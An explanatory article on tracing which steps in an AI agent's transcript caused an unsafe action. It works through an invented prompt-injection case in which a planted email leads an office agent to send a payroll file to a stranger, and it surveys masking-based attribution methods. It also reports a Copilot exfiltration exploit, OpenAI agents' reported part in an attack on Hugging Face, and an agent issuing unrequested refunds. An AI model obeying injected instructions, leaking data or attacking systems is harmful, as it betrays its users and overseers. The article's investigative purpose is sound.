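# Finding the steps in a long AI agent transcript that caused an unsafe action

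## What it means for a step to be decisive

Step attribution is the attempt to trace an AI agent's action back to the parts of its run that caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses "agent" to mean an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on the world on its own. Agents write research reports, buy goods and develop software, and a single run may take hundreds of steps. If the run ends in something harmful, the cause may be many steps earlier. One family of methods removes or covers parts of the record and measures how the model's output changes. Researchers also use these methods on numerical time series such as heart-rate recordings, where covering one reading doesn't change the later ones. Judging whether the methods work on agents requires knowing what the right answer is, but researchers use "decisive step" to mean at least four different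 things.

### How an agent's run becomes a record

Most current agents consist of a language model and a program that connects it to tools. The model reads and writes text. When it writes a request in a set format, for instance to open a file, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text again and writes its next passage.

The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of this loop. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as alternating observations and actions. The first observation contains the standing instructions or the user's request, and later ones contain tool results, retrieved documents and stored memories. Actions include the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls.

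Studies use different conventions for where one step ends and the next begins, so step numbers from different papers are hard to compare. Qian and colleagues count each observation and each action as a separate step. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, count a tool call and its result as one step, while Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, count one passage of reasoning plus one action as one step.

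Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token, usually with some randomness, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. If an action consists of three tokens to which the model gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the action is 0.684. Researchers generally use the logarithm of this probability, called the log-likelihood, which is about −0.38 in this example. Qian and colleagues compute the log-likelihood of the action they want to explain, given the history that led up to it, and examine how it varies as the history changes.

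The chance of a bad outcome from a given point is easy to confuse with the likelihood of the recorded action. Because the software draws tokens at random, an agent restarted from the same point may behave differently each time, so one can estimate this chance by restarting it a hundred times and counting the bad endings. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure a chance of this kind for coding agents by restoring the agent to a point in a failed run, letting it continue many times and counting how often it succeeds. The chance of an outcome covers every string of text that leads to the same result, while the likelihood of a recorded action covers only one exact string. For example, if the outcome is that a file gets sent, runs where the agent attaches the file and runs where it pastes the contents into the message both count.

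### A payroll file goes to a stranger

In an invented example, a user asks an office agent to summarise emails from suppliers, and six steps later the agent has sent the company's payroll file to an outsider. For each step, the right-hand column gives the chance that the run ends with the file sent if the agent continues afresh from that point.

| Step | What enters the record | Chance of sending from here |
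|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary of supplier emails | 0.02 |
| 2 | The agent opens the inbox | 0.02 |
| 3 | The agent reads an email containing an instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address | 0.40 |
| 4 | The agent writes a plan that includes sending the file | 0.93 |
| 5 | The agent opens the payroll file | 0.98 |
| 6 | The agent sends it | (done) |

The numbers at the start can be low even though the malicious email is already in the inbox, because the agent may not read it. Suppose the inbox is large and the agent reads only a sample of it, so about one fresh run in twenty comes across that email. The agent sends the file in 40 out of 100 runs in which it reads the email, so the probability at the start is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02.

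Attackers do use this route. Ezell and colleagues describe an exploit in which security testers put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office agent, to reveal sensitive user information without the user's knowledge. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is usually called prompt injection.

### Four answers to the same question

Most people who read the payroll transcript would blame the email. In this sense, the decisive step is the source of the harm, which is close to what Chen, Sun and colleagues call the primary attribution, the one component that annotators mark as the root cause. In their example, an injected tool result is the root cause of an unsafe tool call, and a component between the two belongs to an "attribution chain" that carries the influence forward. By that scheme, the source in the payroll case is step 3, and steps 4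 and 5 are the chain. The researchers require exactly one root cause per trajectory because a flat list of causes would leave annotators too much room to disagree. But the source alone does not account for the harm, since sixty agents out of a hundred would have read the email and not sent the file.

Debugging research tends to look instead for the agent's earliest error whose correction would have changed the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Who&When dataset, introduced this definition. To test a step, they imagine replacing the agent's action with a correct one, leaving everything before it alone and adjusting everything after it so that the run proceeds correctly. If the failure becomes a success, the error was decisive, and if several errors pass the test, the earliest one counts. In the payroll case this gives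 step 4, since a correct plan would have left the file out. Step 3 cannot qualify, because receiving an email is not a mistake by the agent. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which deals with agents that search for information, explicitly requires the critical step to be a message from the agent, never a tool output or a user message, so an annotator following its rule could not choose the malicious email even if its role were obvious.

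As worded, this test can count a trivial mistake as decisive. If we assume that everything after the corrected step goes right, then correcting the first mistake always rescues a run whose task was still achievable. Annotators therefore have to judge for themselves which errors were serious, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subtle and at times subjective.

They also have to decide what the agent could have known. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues label the decisive error after seeing the whole run. If the email had perfectly imitated a message from the company's payroll provider, the plan at step 4 might not count as an error under the first standard, and the run would then contain no decisive mistake by the agent.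 *Locating Hidden Failures* has a separate category for runs that fail without a single decisive mistake.

Under a third definition, the decisive step is the one that made the harm unavoidable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. In the payroll case that is step 6, because even with the file open, two runs in a hundred still do not send it. Applied strictly, this definition will nearly always pick out the harmful act itself, because a language model gives some probability to almost any next sentence, including one that calls off the act.

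Shen and colleagues avoid this by allowing a tolerance. They declare a point of no return once they are statistically confident that the chance of success is at most 0.15 and stays there for the rest of the run. In the payroll case, only 7 in 100 runs avoid the unsafe action after step 4, so the same tolerance moves the point of no return from step 6 to step 4, given enough continuations to estimate that rate reliably. This change comes only from the threshold, since the agent's behavior is the same.

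Under the remaining definition, the decisive step is the last one at which letting the agent decide again would still change the outcome. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, calls this the point of commitment, and takes the last such step because redoing an early one also redoes everything that follows. Redoing a step means restarting from just before it, so the relevant number is the chance of sending the file after the previous step. Redoing step 4 lowers the chance of sending from 1 to 0.40, while redoing step 5 lowers it only to 0.93, and redoing step 6 to 0.98. An investigator who requires a change of at least ten percentage points will therefore name step 4, but a threshold of five points gives step 5, and a threshold of one point gives step 6. In practice, the result also depends heavily on the number of reruns, because a few reruns can easily miss a small change. If the investigator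 redoes step 6 twenty times, there is about a two-in-three chance that every run will send the file and the step will look as though it made no difference.

Shen and colleagues also divide the total loss among the steps according to how much each one moved the chance of the unsafe action, so an analysis need not name a single step. In the payroll example, the email accounts for about 39% of the rise, the plan 54%, opening the file 5% and sending it 2%. The plan is the decisive step in their sense because it moved the chance the most, but the email is not far behind. I don't think these shares alone settle who or what deserves the blame.

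In real runs too, different definitions can pick out steps that are far apart. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents working at a command line. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, had become unrecoverable by about step 12 and had shown a first outward sign of trouble by about step 16. The annotators called a run unrecoverable when they saw no later recovery, which doesn't show that recovery was impossible. Even so, two investigators using different definitions could easily give answers five or ten steps apart for the same run without either misreading the transcript.

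### Editing the transcript and running the agent again

An investigator can test what a step did in two ways. The first is to change or delete the step, leave every later step as recorded, and measure the probability the model now assigns to the target action (the unsafe action under investigation). No tool runs and the agent writes nothing new. The second is to change the step, discard everything after it, and let the agent continue from there.

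The edit measures the step's direct effect on the target action, with all later steps left as they were. The rerun measures its total effect, which includes any effect it has through the later steps. In the payroll case, the chance of sending is 0.98 just before step 6. Blanking out the email but keeping the plan and the opened file might lower the chance to 0.95, because the plan still names the file and the outside address. The direct effect of the email is then 0.03. Blanking out the email and letting the agent write a new plan lowers the chance to almost zero, because no other message in the inbox asks for payroll data, so the total effect is close to 0.98.

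Standard causal analysis treats the difference as an indirect effect. *CausalAbstain* (2025), a paper on when multilingual models should decline to answer, expresses the total effect as the sum of a direct effect and the effects that pass through intermediate text. It calculates the direct effect by holding the intermediate text fixed. In the payroll case, nearly all of the email's effect passes through the plan.

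Experiments on models' written reasoning suggest that this pattern is common. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports tests that altered or deleted one reasoning step at a time while keeping the others intact. In the vast majority of cases, the change had no meaningful effect on whether the model could reach its answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover what it needs from the other steps. A score near zero after such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the step was unimportant when the model produced the chain.

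Evidence also suggests that a written plan can itself influence the next action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 396 pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that originally went with the prompt. The reasoning had less influence when the model already had a strong preference. So if an email leads an agent to write "send the file" in its plan, the plan itself can affect whether the agent sends it, and an investigator who tests the email while keeping the plan fixed will miss most of the email's effect.

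The size of a total effect also depends on what the investigator compares. If the comparison uses the recorded run, in which the agent had almost decided to send, the email accounts for nearly all of the 0.98, but that figure describes only this run. To estimate what such an email does to such an agent on average, the investigator can use fresh runs in which the agent reads the same email. The email then accounts for about 0.40, because the agent ignores it in most of those runs.

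### Plausible answers and faithful ones

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what influenced the model, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. An attribution is often both, but an email that demands a payroll file looks like the cause whether or not it had any effect. Suppose the agent had a stored memory that outside accountants receive the payroll file every month, and would have sent it that day even without the email. Blaming the email in step 3 would still be plausible, but it would be wrong.

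A step can look like a mistake without lowering the agent's chance of success. Shen and colleagues asked AI judges to read failed coding runs and mark the first mistake, then restarted the agent from before and after the marked steps. For 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it.

Whether a score is faithful depends on the effect it is meant to measure. A method that edits the transcript and gives the payroll email a score of 0.03 has correctly measured the email's direct effect, but that score is badly misleading if read as an answer to whether the action would have happened without the email.

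### What investigators need the answer for

The most common reason to look for a cause is to fix it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies preventing future incidents as the main goal of incident analysis, and a wrong attribution can lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of operators who retrain a model when they should have quarantined its poisoned memory. In the payroll case, an engineer who considers step 3 decisive will screen incoming mail, one who chooses step 4 will train the agent to ignore instructions from strangers, and one who chooses step 6 will require a person to approve outgoing attachments. All three repairs are sensible. When the goal is repair, the definitions conflict less than they seem to because each identifies a different place to intervene, though an engineer with time for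 only one repair still has to choose.

Errors matter more when the analysis is used for accountability, because somebody has to answer for the result. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and carry out "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not yet described how to do such an analysis. The demand became more pressing in July 2026, when some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Jerusalem Post reported that a coalition of US states had written to OpenAI demanding transparency and accountability. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of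 the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

Investigators may also need to know whether someone outside induced the act. The payroll agent acted on a stranger's instruction. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its models' actions in the Hugging Face case to their attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations. On that account, the act originated in the task and the agents' pursuit of it. Other cases are harder to classify. Qian and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that issues a refund when the customer has only asked about a late parcel, because its memory holds records of past refunds that earned high ratings. Nobody attacked that agent and no tool failed, so looking for an intruder or an error message would not reveal the cause.

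In the payroll case, the email raised the chance of sending the file from 0.02 to 0.40, which is strong evidence of outside influence. But an agent that sends a payroll file to a stranger in 40 runs out of 100 also has a serious weakness. A better-trained agent might have sent it in one run out of 100 after reading the same email.

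## How masking methods for time series work

The idea of testing part of an input by covering it up is older than language-model agents. Hospitals and banks use neural networks to read long series of measurements or transactions, and doctors and fraud analysts want to know which entries led to an alarm. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, explain why removing one value at a time and measuring the change in the prediction works badly in intensive care. Their records hold 231 measurements every five minutes for a week, or 465,696 values, which is too many to test one by one. Removing single values also breaks the continuity of the series, and the resulting scores looked like random noise. They recommend methods that learn a mask for all the values together.

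### Dynamask

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced a masking method called Dynamask. Its input is a table X with a row for each time and a column for each feature, such as heart rate or blood pressure. A trained model f turns X into a prediction f(X), and Dynamask never changes f. The mask M is a table of the same shape as X, filled with numbers between 0 and 1. A number near 1 means the prediction depends on the corresponding reading in X, and a number near 0 means it doesn't.

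To find out which readings the model needs, the method blends each one with a stand-in:

x′ₜ = mₜ · xₜ + (1 − mₜ) · μₜ

Here xₜ is the reading at time t, mₜ is its mask value, μₜ is the stand-in and x′ₜ is the blended reading that goes into the model. If mₜ is 1, the reading is unchanged, and if mₜ is 0, the stand-in replaces it completely. The formula applies to each feature separately.

Crabbé and van der Schaar build the stand-in from the same feature's values at nearby times, because a model may respond to a local change, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure, and smoothing removes it. The simplest stand-in is the average of all readings from W steps before t to W steps after it. For forecasting, where later values aren't known yet, they average only the current reading and the W readings before it. They also describe a Gaussian blur, which gives the reading at time t′ the weight exp(−(t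 − t′)² / 2σ²). The width σ grows as the mask value falls, so a reading with a lower mask value is blurred over a wider stretch of the series.

The method then searches for the mask with the lowest loss, which has three parts:

loss = E + λ · S + κ · J

The error E measures how far the prediction moves when the blended series replaces the original. It is the squared difference between f(X′) and f(X) for a model that predicts a number, and the cross-entropy between them for a classifier. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each class the same probability as it did for the original series.

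S penalises masks of the wrong size. The user chooses a share a of all readings, for instance 10%. The method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest, compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the share of ones is a, and adds up the squared differences. S is therefore zero only if exactly that share of the mask values equals 1 and the rest equal 0. The penalty also makes the mask easier to read, because it leaves few values between 0 and 1.

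J adds up the jumps |mₜ₊₁ − mₜ| between neighbouring mask values, so it is low when important readings are next to each other. The weights λ and κ set how much S and J count. J is optional and contains no information about the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe it as a prior belief or a user preference.

The method searches for the mask by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each mask value, which give the change in the loss when that value rises slightly. The method first sets every mask value to 0.5. In each round, it computes the slopes, moves each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and resets anything below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. It typically runs for 1,000 rounds. (The paper's pseudocode adds the slope, which would raise the loss. Descent requires subtracting it.) λ typically grows from 0.1 to 100 over these rounds. The early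 rounds therefore raise the mask values of readings that the prediction depends on, and the later ones force all the values towards 0 or 1.

A user who doesn't know what share of the readings to keep can fit several masks and take the smallest one that keeps the error below a chosen tolerance. A deletion variant searches for the readings whose replacement changes the prediction most. The two versions can disagree when a series contains the same information twice. Keeping either copy is enough to preserve the prediction, so the standard version can give the other a score of zero, while the deletion variant must replace both copies to change the prediction.

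### Five readings by hand

Suppose the series is 2, 2, 8, 2, 2 and the model adds the third and fifth readings, so it predicts 10. The stand-in for each reading is the average of that reading and its immediate neighbours (W = 1), or of the two available readings at either end. The user asks for one important reading out of five (a = 0.2) and at first leaves out the jump penalty.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
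|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Stand-in | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Blend when every mask value is 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Mask after one round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From the first blend, the model predicts 6 + 2 = 8, and the error is (8 − 10)² = 4. Only the third mask value affects this error. The third blended reading is 8m₃ + 4(1 − m₃), so the prediction is 6 + 4m₃ and the error is 16(1 − m₃)². The error's slope is −32(1 − m₃), which is −16 at the start. With a step size of 0.01, m₃ rises by 0.16 to 0.66 and the error falls to about 1.85. The size penalty has little effect yet, because at its starting weight it changes each slope by only 0.1.

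As λ grows, the size penalty pushes the other four values to 0 and the third to 1. The model's input is now 2, 4, 8, 4, 2, and it still predicts 10. The error and the size penalty are both zero, so no mask could do better.

This answer is wrong because the model also uses the fifth reading. Dynamask gives that reading a score of 0 because its stand-in is also 2, so replacing it changes nothing. Asking for two important readings doesn't fix this, because once the mask keeps the third reading, the error is zero whichever other reading it keeps. Adding the jump penalty breaks the tie, but the correct mask 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 has jumps adding up to 3, while the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 has jumps adding up to only 2. The method would therefore report the third reading along with either the second or the fourth, both of which the model ignores.

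This series is deliberately awkward, but real measurements often contain long flat stretches. A low score can mean that the model did not use a reading, or only that the reading was similar to its neighbours.

### What to put in place of a masked value

A different replacement value would have revealed the fifth reading's effect. The table shows how much the same model's prediction changes when one reading is fully masked and the others are unchanged.

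| Stand-in | Change from masking reading 3 | Change from masking reading 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of neighbours | −4 | 0 |
| Average of the whole series (3.2) | −4.8 | +1.2 |
| Zero | −8 | −2 |

Replacing masked values with zero gives the clearest result here, but zero can itself be meaningful. A hospital model, for example, could treat a heart rate of zero as a sign that the patient is dead rather than as a missing reading. *ARTA* (2026), a paper on making anomaly detectors robust to small disturbances, instead uses each sensor's average over the sequence, to avoid artificial jumps that the detector could react to.

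Zero is a safer choice if the data have been rescaled so that zero is the average across all patients. Enguehard (2023) found in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* that zeros worked better on such data than Dynamask's fixed stand-ins. He suggests this is because many measurements barely change during one patient's stay. If a patient's blood pressure is low throughout, their average is low too, so replacing a reading with that average hides very little. The fifth reading in the example disappeared for the same reason.

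Enguehard's main objection to Dynamask is that it replaces masked values using only nearby ones, while series often contain patterns that extend over long periods. He gives the example of a series with identical spikes at regular intervals, followed by a larger one at the end. Only the last spike is likely to matter to the model. But blurring the third spike or flattening it to an average breaks the regular pattern, which may change the model's prediction and would then make the third spike look important. It would be better to replace it with another ordinary spike, but this requires information from elsewhere in the series.

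His method therefore learns the stand-ins together with the mask:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · NN(x)

NN is a small neural network that reads the whole series and produces a replacement for every value. Enguehard mostly uses a type that reads the series in both directions, although one that reads only forwards did slightly better on hospital data. The mask is still needed because without it, NN could move the needed information into a small part of the series and leave the rest blank. The result would look like a neat explanation but would not show where the information had originally been.

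The loss changes as well:

loss = λ₁ · |m| + λ₂ · |NN(x)| + E

|m| is the sum of the mask values, |NN(x)| is the sum of the sizes of the replacement values, and E is the prediction error as before. The first term favours masking as much as possible. The second is there because the network could otherwise copy the input. The mask could then be zero everywhere, the prediction would stay the same, and every reading would look unimportant. With the penalty in place, the replacements stay close to zero unless a larger value helps to preserve the prediction. The user no longer has to choose a share a, which Enguehard considers hard to set and expensive to tune.

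The penalty discourages copying but doesn't prevent it. Enguehard sets both weights to 1, so keeping a reading adds 1 to the loss, while copying it through the network adds only the size of the reading. For a rescaled reading of 0.3, copying adds just 0.3, so by this formula the reading can get a score near zero even though the model needs it. Extreme readings don't have this problem, because copying them adds more to the loss than keeping them.

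In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods for using ad hoc objectives and for giving the model inputs unlike its training data. The second problem is more serious, because a model's response to a strange input may be poor evidence of how it handled the real one. Their own method, TimeX++, uses a network called a generator to turn the masked series back into a realistic one, and penalises the generator if its outputs, taken together, differ from real data. This penalty can only make strange inputs less likely, although the paper presents the method as eliminating the problem.

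None of these masks shows whether a reading raised or lowered the prediction. Enguehard acknowledges this limit in his method, and *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) makes the same objection to mask methods in general. In the payroll case, a company rule against sending files to strangers could score as high as the malicious email, since removing either would change the probability of sending.

### TimeSHAP

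*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) was designed to explain a bank's fraud detection model using only its inputs and scores, so it needs no gradients. The input is a sequence of events on an account, such as logins, payments and password changes, each with many features. To find out which events mattered, the method switches off whole events by replacing their features with the average values from the training data.

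Each event's credit is its Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory. If we start with every event off and switch them on one at a time, each event changes the fraud score by an amount that depends on which events are already on. An event's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order. This accounts for events that matter only in combination, such as a password change followed by a large payment.

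Instead of going through the orders one by one, TimeSHAP fits a simple formula to the model's scores:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₗzₗ

There are l events, and zᵢ is 1 if event i is on and 0 if it is off. The number w₀ is the model's score with everything off, and wᵢ is the credit for event i. The method runs the model on many combinations of events and chooses the credits that bring g closest to the model's actual scores, measured by squared error. Each combination counts with the weight

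(l − 1) / [C(l, k) · k · (l − k)]

where k is the number of events that are on and C(l, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of l. With four events, a combination with one or three events on has a weight of 0.25, while one with two events on has a weight of 0.125. For all events on or all off, the formula divides by zero, which in practice means that g must match the model exactly in those two cases. The credits therefore add up to the difference between the real score and w₀. If the fit covers every combination, the credits are exactly the Shapley values, and otherwise they are estimates.

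The number of combinations doubles with every additional event. Twenty events already have 1,048,576 combinations, and half of the sequences that Bento and colleagues sampled had about 139 events or more. They save computation by treating the older events as a single block. To decide where the block ends, they split the sequence into an older and a newer part and calculate the Shapley value of each. With only two parts, this takes four runs of the model. Here is an invented example:

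| Events switched on | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Older part only | 0.06 |
| Newer part only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.83 |

Switching on the older part adds 0.01 if done first and 0.03 if done second, so its Shapley value is 0.02. The newer part's value is 0.76, and together they account for the full rise of 0.78. The method first tries a split just before the latest event, then moves the split back one event at a time. It stops when the older part's Shapley value falls below a threshold, which Bento and colleagues set at 0.025. In this example it would stop here and treat the older part as one event. If that part contained 12 of the 20 events, the number of combinations would fall from 1,048,576 to 512.

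This shortcut assumes that old events have little influence. Bento and colleagues justify this partly by noting that recurrent networks, the type they were explaining, tend to retain little from the distant past. But an agent's transcript begins with the user's request and the standing instructions, which can matter at every later step. The test also measures only the combined effect of the block. If one old event raised the score by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, the total could be close to zero, and the method would group both with the unimportant events.

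### StateMask runs the environment again

Dynamask, its successor and TimeSHAP all edit a fixed input. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the consequences of each change play out. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to collect rewards such as points in a game. The method is meant to find which moments in a game decide an agent's final reward, by identifying when the agent could act at random without lowering that reward.

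They train a second network, the mask network, which receives the same view of the game as the agent and outputs 0 or 1 at every step. If it outputs 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random different action takes its place. The game then continues from the new situation, the agent responds to it, and the mask network produces its next output. Training aims to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

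where η is the average total reward over many games. A network that never interfered would have a difference of zero, so Cheng and colleagues also require it to randomise at least a set share of the steps. It has to find steps where a random action does little damage. The importance of a step is the probability that the network leaves the agent's action alone.

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth. While the ball is travelling towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle at random without affecting the result, so the mask network learns to randomise those steps. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, a random move would probably lose the point, so those steps get high importance scores.

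Each round of training consists of playing the game with the current mask network, estimating whether randomising at each step led to more or less reward than expected, and adjusting the network accordingly. The masked agent's reward can swing back and forth between too low and too high. Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict each adjustment so that, in theory, the gap between this reward and its target never widens.

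Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced a simpler version a year later in *RICE*. They assume that a random action is on average no better than the agent's own, so masking can never raise the expected reward. Training can then maximise the masked agent's reward plus a bonus α for every randomised step. Suppose that randomising each of three steps would lower the expected reward by 0.02, 0.50 and 0.04 respectively, and that these losses add up. With a bonus of 0.1, the network learns to randomise the first and third steps but not the second. With a bonus of 0.6, it would randomise all three, so the number of steps treated as important depends partly on the user's choice of α.

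In an investigation of a harmful run, the steps that the method identifies as important depend on what counts as reward. If the payroll agent were rewarded for summarising supplier emails, the method would identify steps that affected the summary. The investigator would have to define the reward as sending the file, so that the important steps are those where a random action would have prevented it from being sent.

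StateMask comes much closer to measuring a total effect than the methods that edit a fixed input, because the game continues after every random action. It doesn't quite measure the total effect of a single step, because the network randomises many steps in the same game and the effect of one random move can depend on the others. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss important steps whose effects on the reward cancel out. It also needs a simulator, because random actions would be dangerous in real settings such as driving.

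### What changes when the input is a transcript

The four methods have different requirements:

| Method | What it changes | What it puts there instead | Needs gradients from the model it explains | Runs the environment again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | Single readings, by degrees | Average or blur of nearby readings | Yes | No |
| Enguehard's method | Single readings, by degrees | Values from a second network | Yes | No |
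| TimeSHAP | Whole events, on or off | Average from the training data | No | No |
| StateMask | The agent's actions, on or off | A random action | No | Yes |

A mask value of 0.5 turned a reading of 8 into a 6 by blending it with a replacement value, but the text of an email can't be averaged like a number. *Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) notes that its general description of time-series prediction also covers sequences of tokens. This is true in that both involve predicting something from an ordered input, but blending does not carry over so easily. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a program could blend those lists, but a point halfway between "send" and "delete" corresponds to no word and would be unlike any input the model was trained on.

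Keeping or removing whole steps avoids this problem and still allows gradient descent. In TimeX++, Zheng and colleagues draw a mask of zeros and ones, then calculate gradients as if the values could vary smoothly, which is a workable approximation. De Felice and colleagues note that clinicians may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" in a series of measurements. Transcript steps are easier to discuss because they describe events, such as "the agent read the email".

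Masking methods for time series can replace a hidden value with an average. The average of a patient's heart rate at 10:00 and at 10:10, for example, is a reasonable guess for 10:05. Steps in a transcript can't be averaged this way. In the payroll transcript, the malicious email comes between the opening of the inbox and a plan to send the file, and no step is halfway between those two. A training set can't supply an average email either. Replacing a step with a random action is just as difficult. A game agent has a limited set of moves, all of which the game can carry out, but a language model's action can be any text, and a random string would rarely be a valid tool call.

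The investigator therefore has to choose or write a replacement, and the choice determines what the score measures. Replacing the malicious email with an ordinary invoice tests the effect of the whole email. Removing only the sentence that asks for the payroll file tests the effect of that request. Deleting the entire tool result could leave a tool call without an answer. The model might then behave differently because the transcript looks broken, which is the same problem as the missing spike in Enguehard's example.

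**Access to gradients** is the easiest assumption to satisfy. The company that trained a model can compute gradients, and so can anyone who can download its weights. An outside investigator of a closed model usually can't, and so can't use Dynamask or its successor. TimeSHAP needs only the model's score, but for an agent that score would be the probability of the target action, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. StateMask needs only the agent's actions.

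A hospital model doesn't produce the heart rates it reads, whereas the payroll agent's transcript includes a plan that the agent wrote after reading the email. Masking the email leaves that plan in place, so it misses the effect the email had through the plan. It also produces an unrealistic transcript, in which the agent plans to send the payroll file to an outside address that appears nowhere earlier.

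Of the four methods, only StateMask avoids this, because it reruns every later step. To use it on the payroll agent, an investigator would need to run the agent many times in a working copy of the inbox, files and mail system, which a saved transcript doesn't provide.

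## What tests on numerical series show

Researchers test masking methods on numerical series in two ways. In one, they build artificial series in which they know which readings matter, then check whether a method finds them. In the other, they take real data, delete the readings a method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. The two kinds of test often disagree, and even scores on the same test have differed widely between papers.

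### Series with planted answers

For their easiest test, Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote the model themselves. It receives 50 features at 50 times and adds up the squares of certain features' readings at certain times, ignoring all other readings. They scored each method on precision (the share of readings marked important that really are) and recall (the share of important readings that the method marks). Both depend on how high a reading's score must be for it to count as marked, so they averaged each measure over all cut-offs.

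When only a few features mattered, Dynamask had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.58. The four methods compared with it had equally good precision, but their recall was only 0.14 to 0.16. One of them was integrated gradients, an older method that scales the whole series up from zero to its real values, averages the model's slope for each reading along the way, and multiplies that average by the reading.

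This gap overstates Dynamask's advantage. If the cut-off moves evenly from 0 to 1, average recall equals the average score of the important readings. The model squares its inputs, so a reading of 3 contributes 9 to the prediction and a reading of 1 contributes 1. Integrated gradients gives them those credits, which become 1 and 0.11 when rescaled to a maximum of 1. If these are the only important readings, average recall is about 0.56, even though the method found both and measured their effects correctly. Dynamask's size penalty pushes scores towards 0 or 1, so it does better on this measure without necessarily ranking the readings any better.

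In a harder test, called State, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a neural network on artificial data. Each series has three features at 200 times and switches between two hidden states. The label at each time depends on the second feature in one state and on the third feature in the other, so exactly one reading in three matters. Two later papers repeated this test:

| Tested by | Dynamask (precision / recall) | Enguehard's method | Integrated gradients |
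|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88 / 0.70 | not yet published | 0.56 / 0.78 |
| Enguehard | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Jang and colleagues | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.36 |

Dynamask had much better precision than integrated gradients in 2021 but much worse precision in both later papers. Enguehard attributes the differences from the 2021 results to errors in Dynamask's original code. His own method did well in his paper, but its recall was close to zero when Jang and colleagues ran it. The settings may explain this, since Enguehard found that reducing one of his two weights from 1 to 0.1 cut recall from 0.75 to 0.08. An investigator with a real case has no planted answer that would reveal such a failure.

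Results also vary with the data. Jang and colleagues tested Enguehard's method on a different artificial dataset, Switch-Feature, and found a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.75. Its recall was much higher than that of integrated gradients. Zheng and colleagues used another artificial dataset, FreqShapes, and measured a combined precision and recall score of 0.75 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for Dynamask. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested on time series came close to reproducing the planted answer.

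Planted answers have a weakness too. Jang and colleagues point out that the trained model may not use the readings the experimenter planted. If a series jumps to a higher level for 60 readings, for example, a model may need only the jump. A method that marks only the jump would then be right about the model but still score low. Newer tests try to make such shortcuts easier to detect. *AnchorMoE* (2026), for instance, describes artificial series in which misleading patterns compete with the planted ones.

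### Deleting the top-ranked readings

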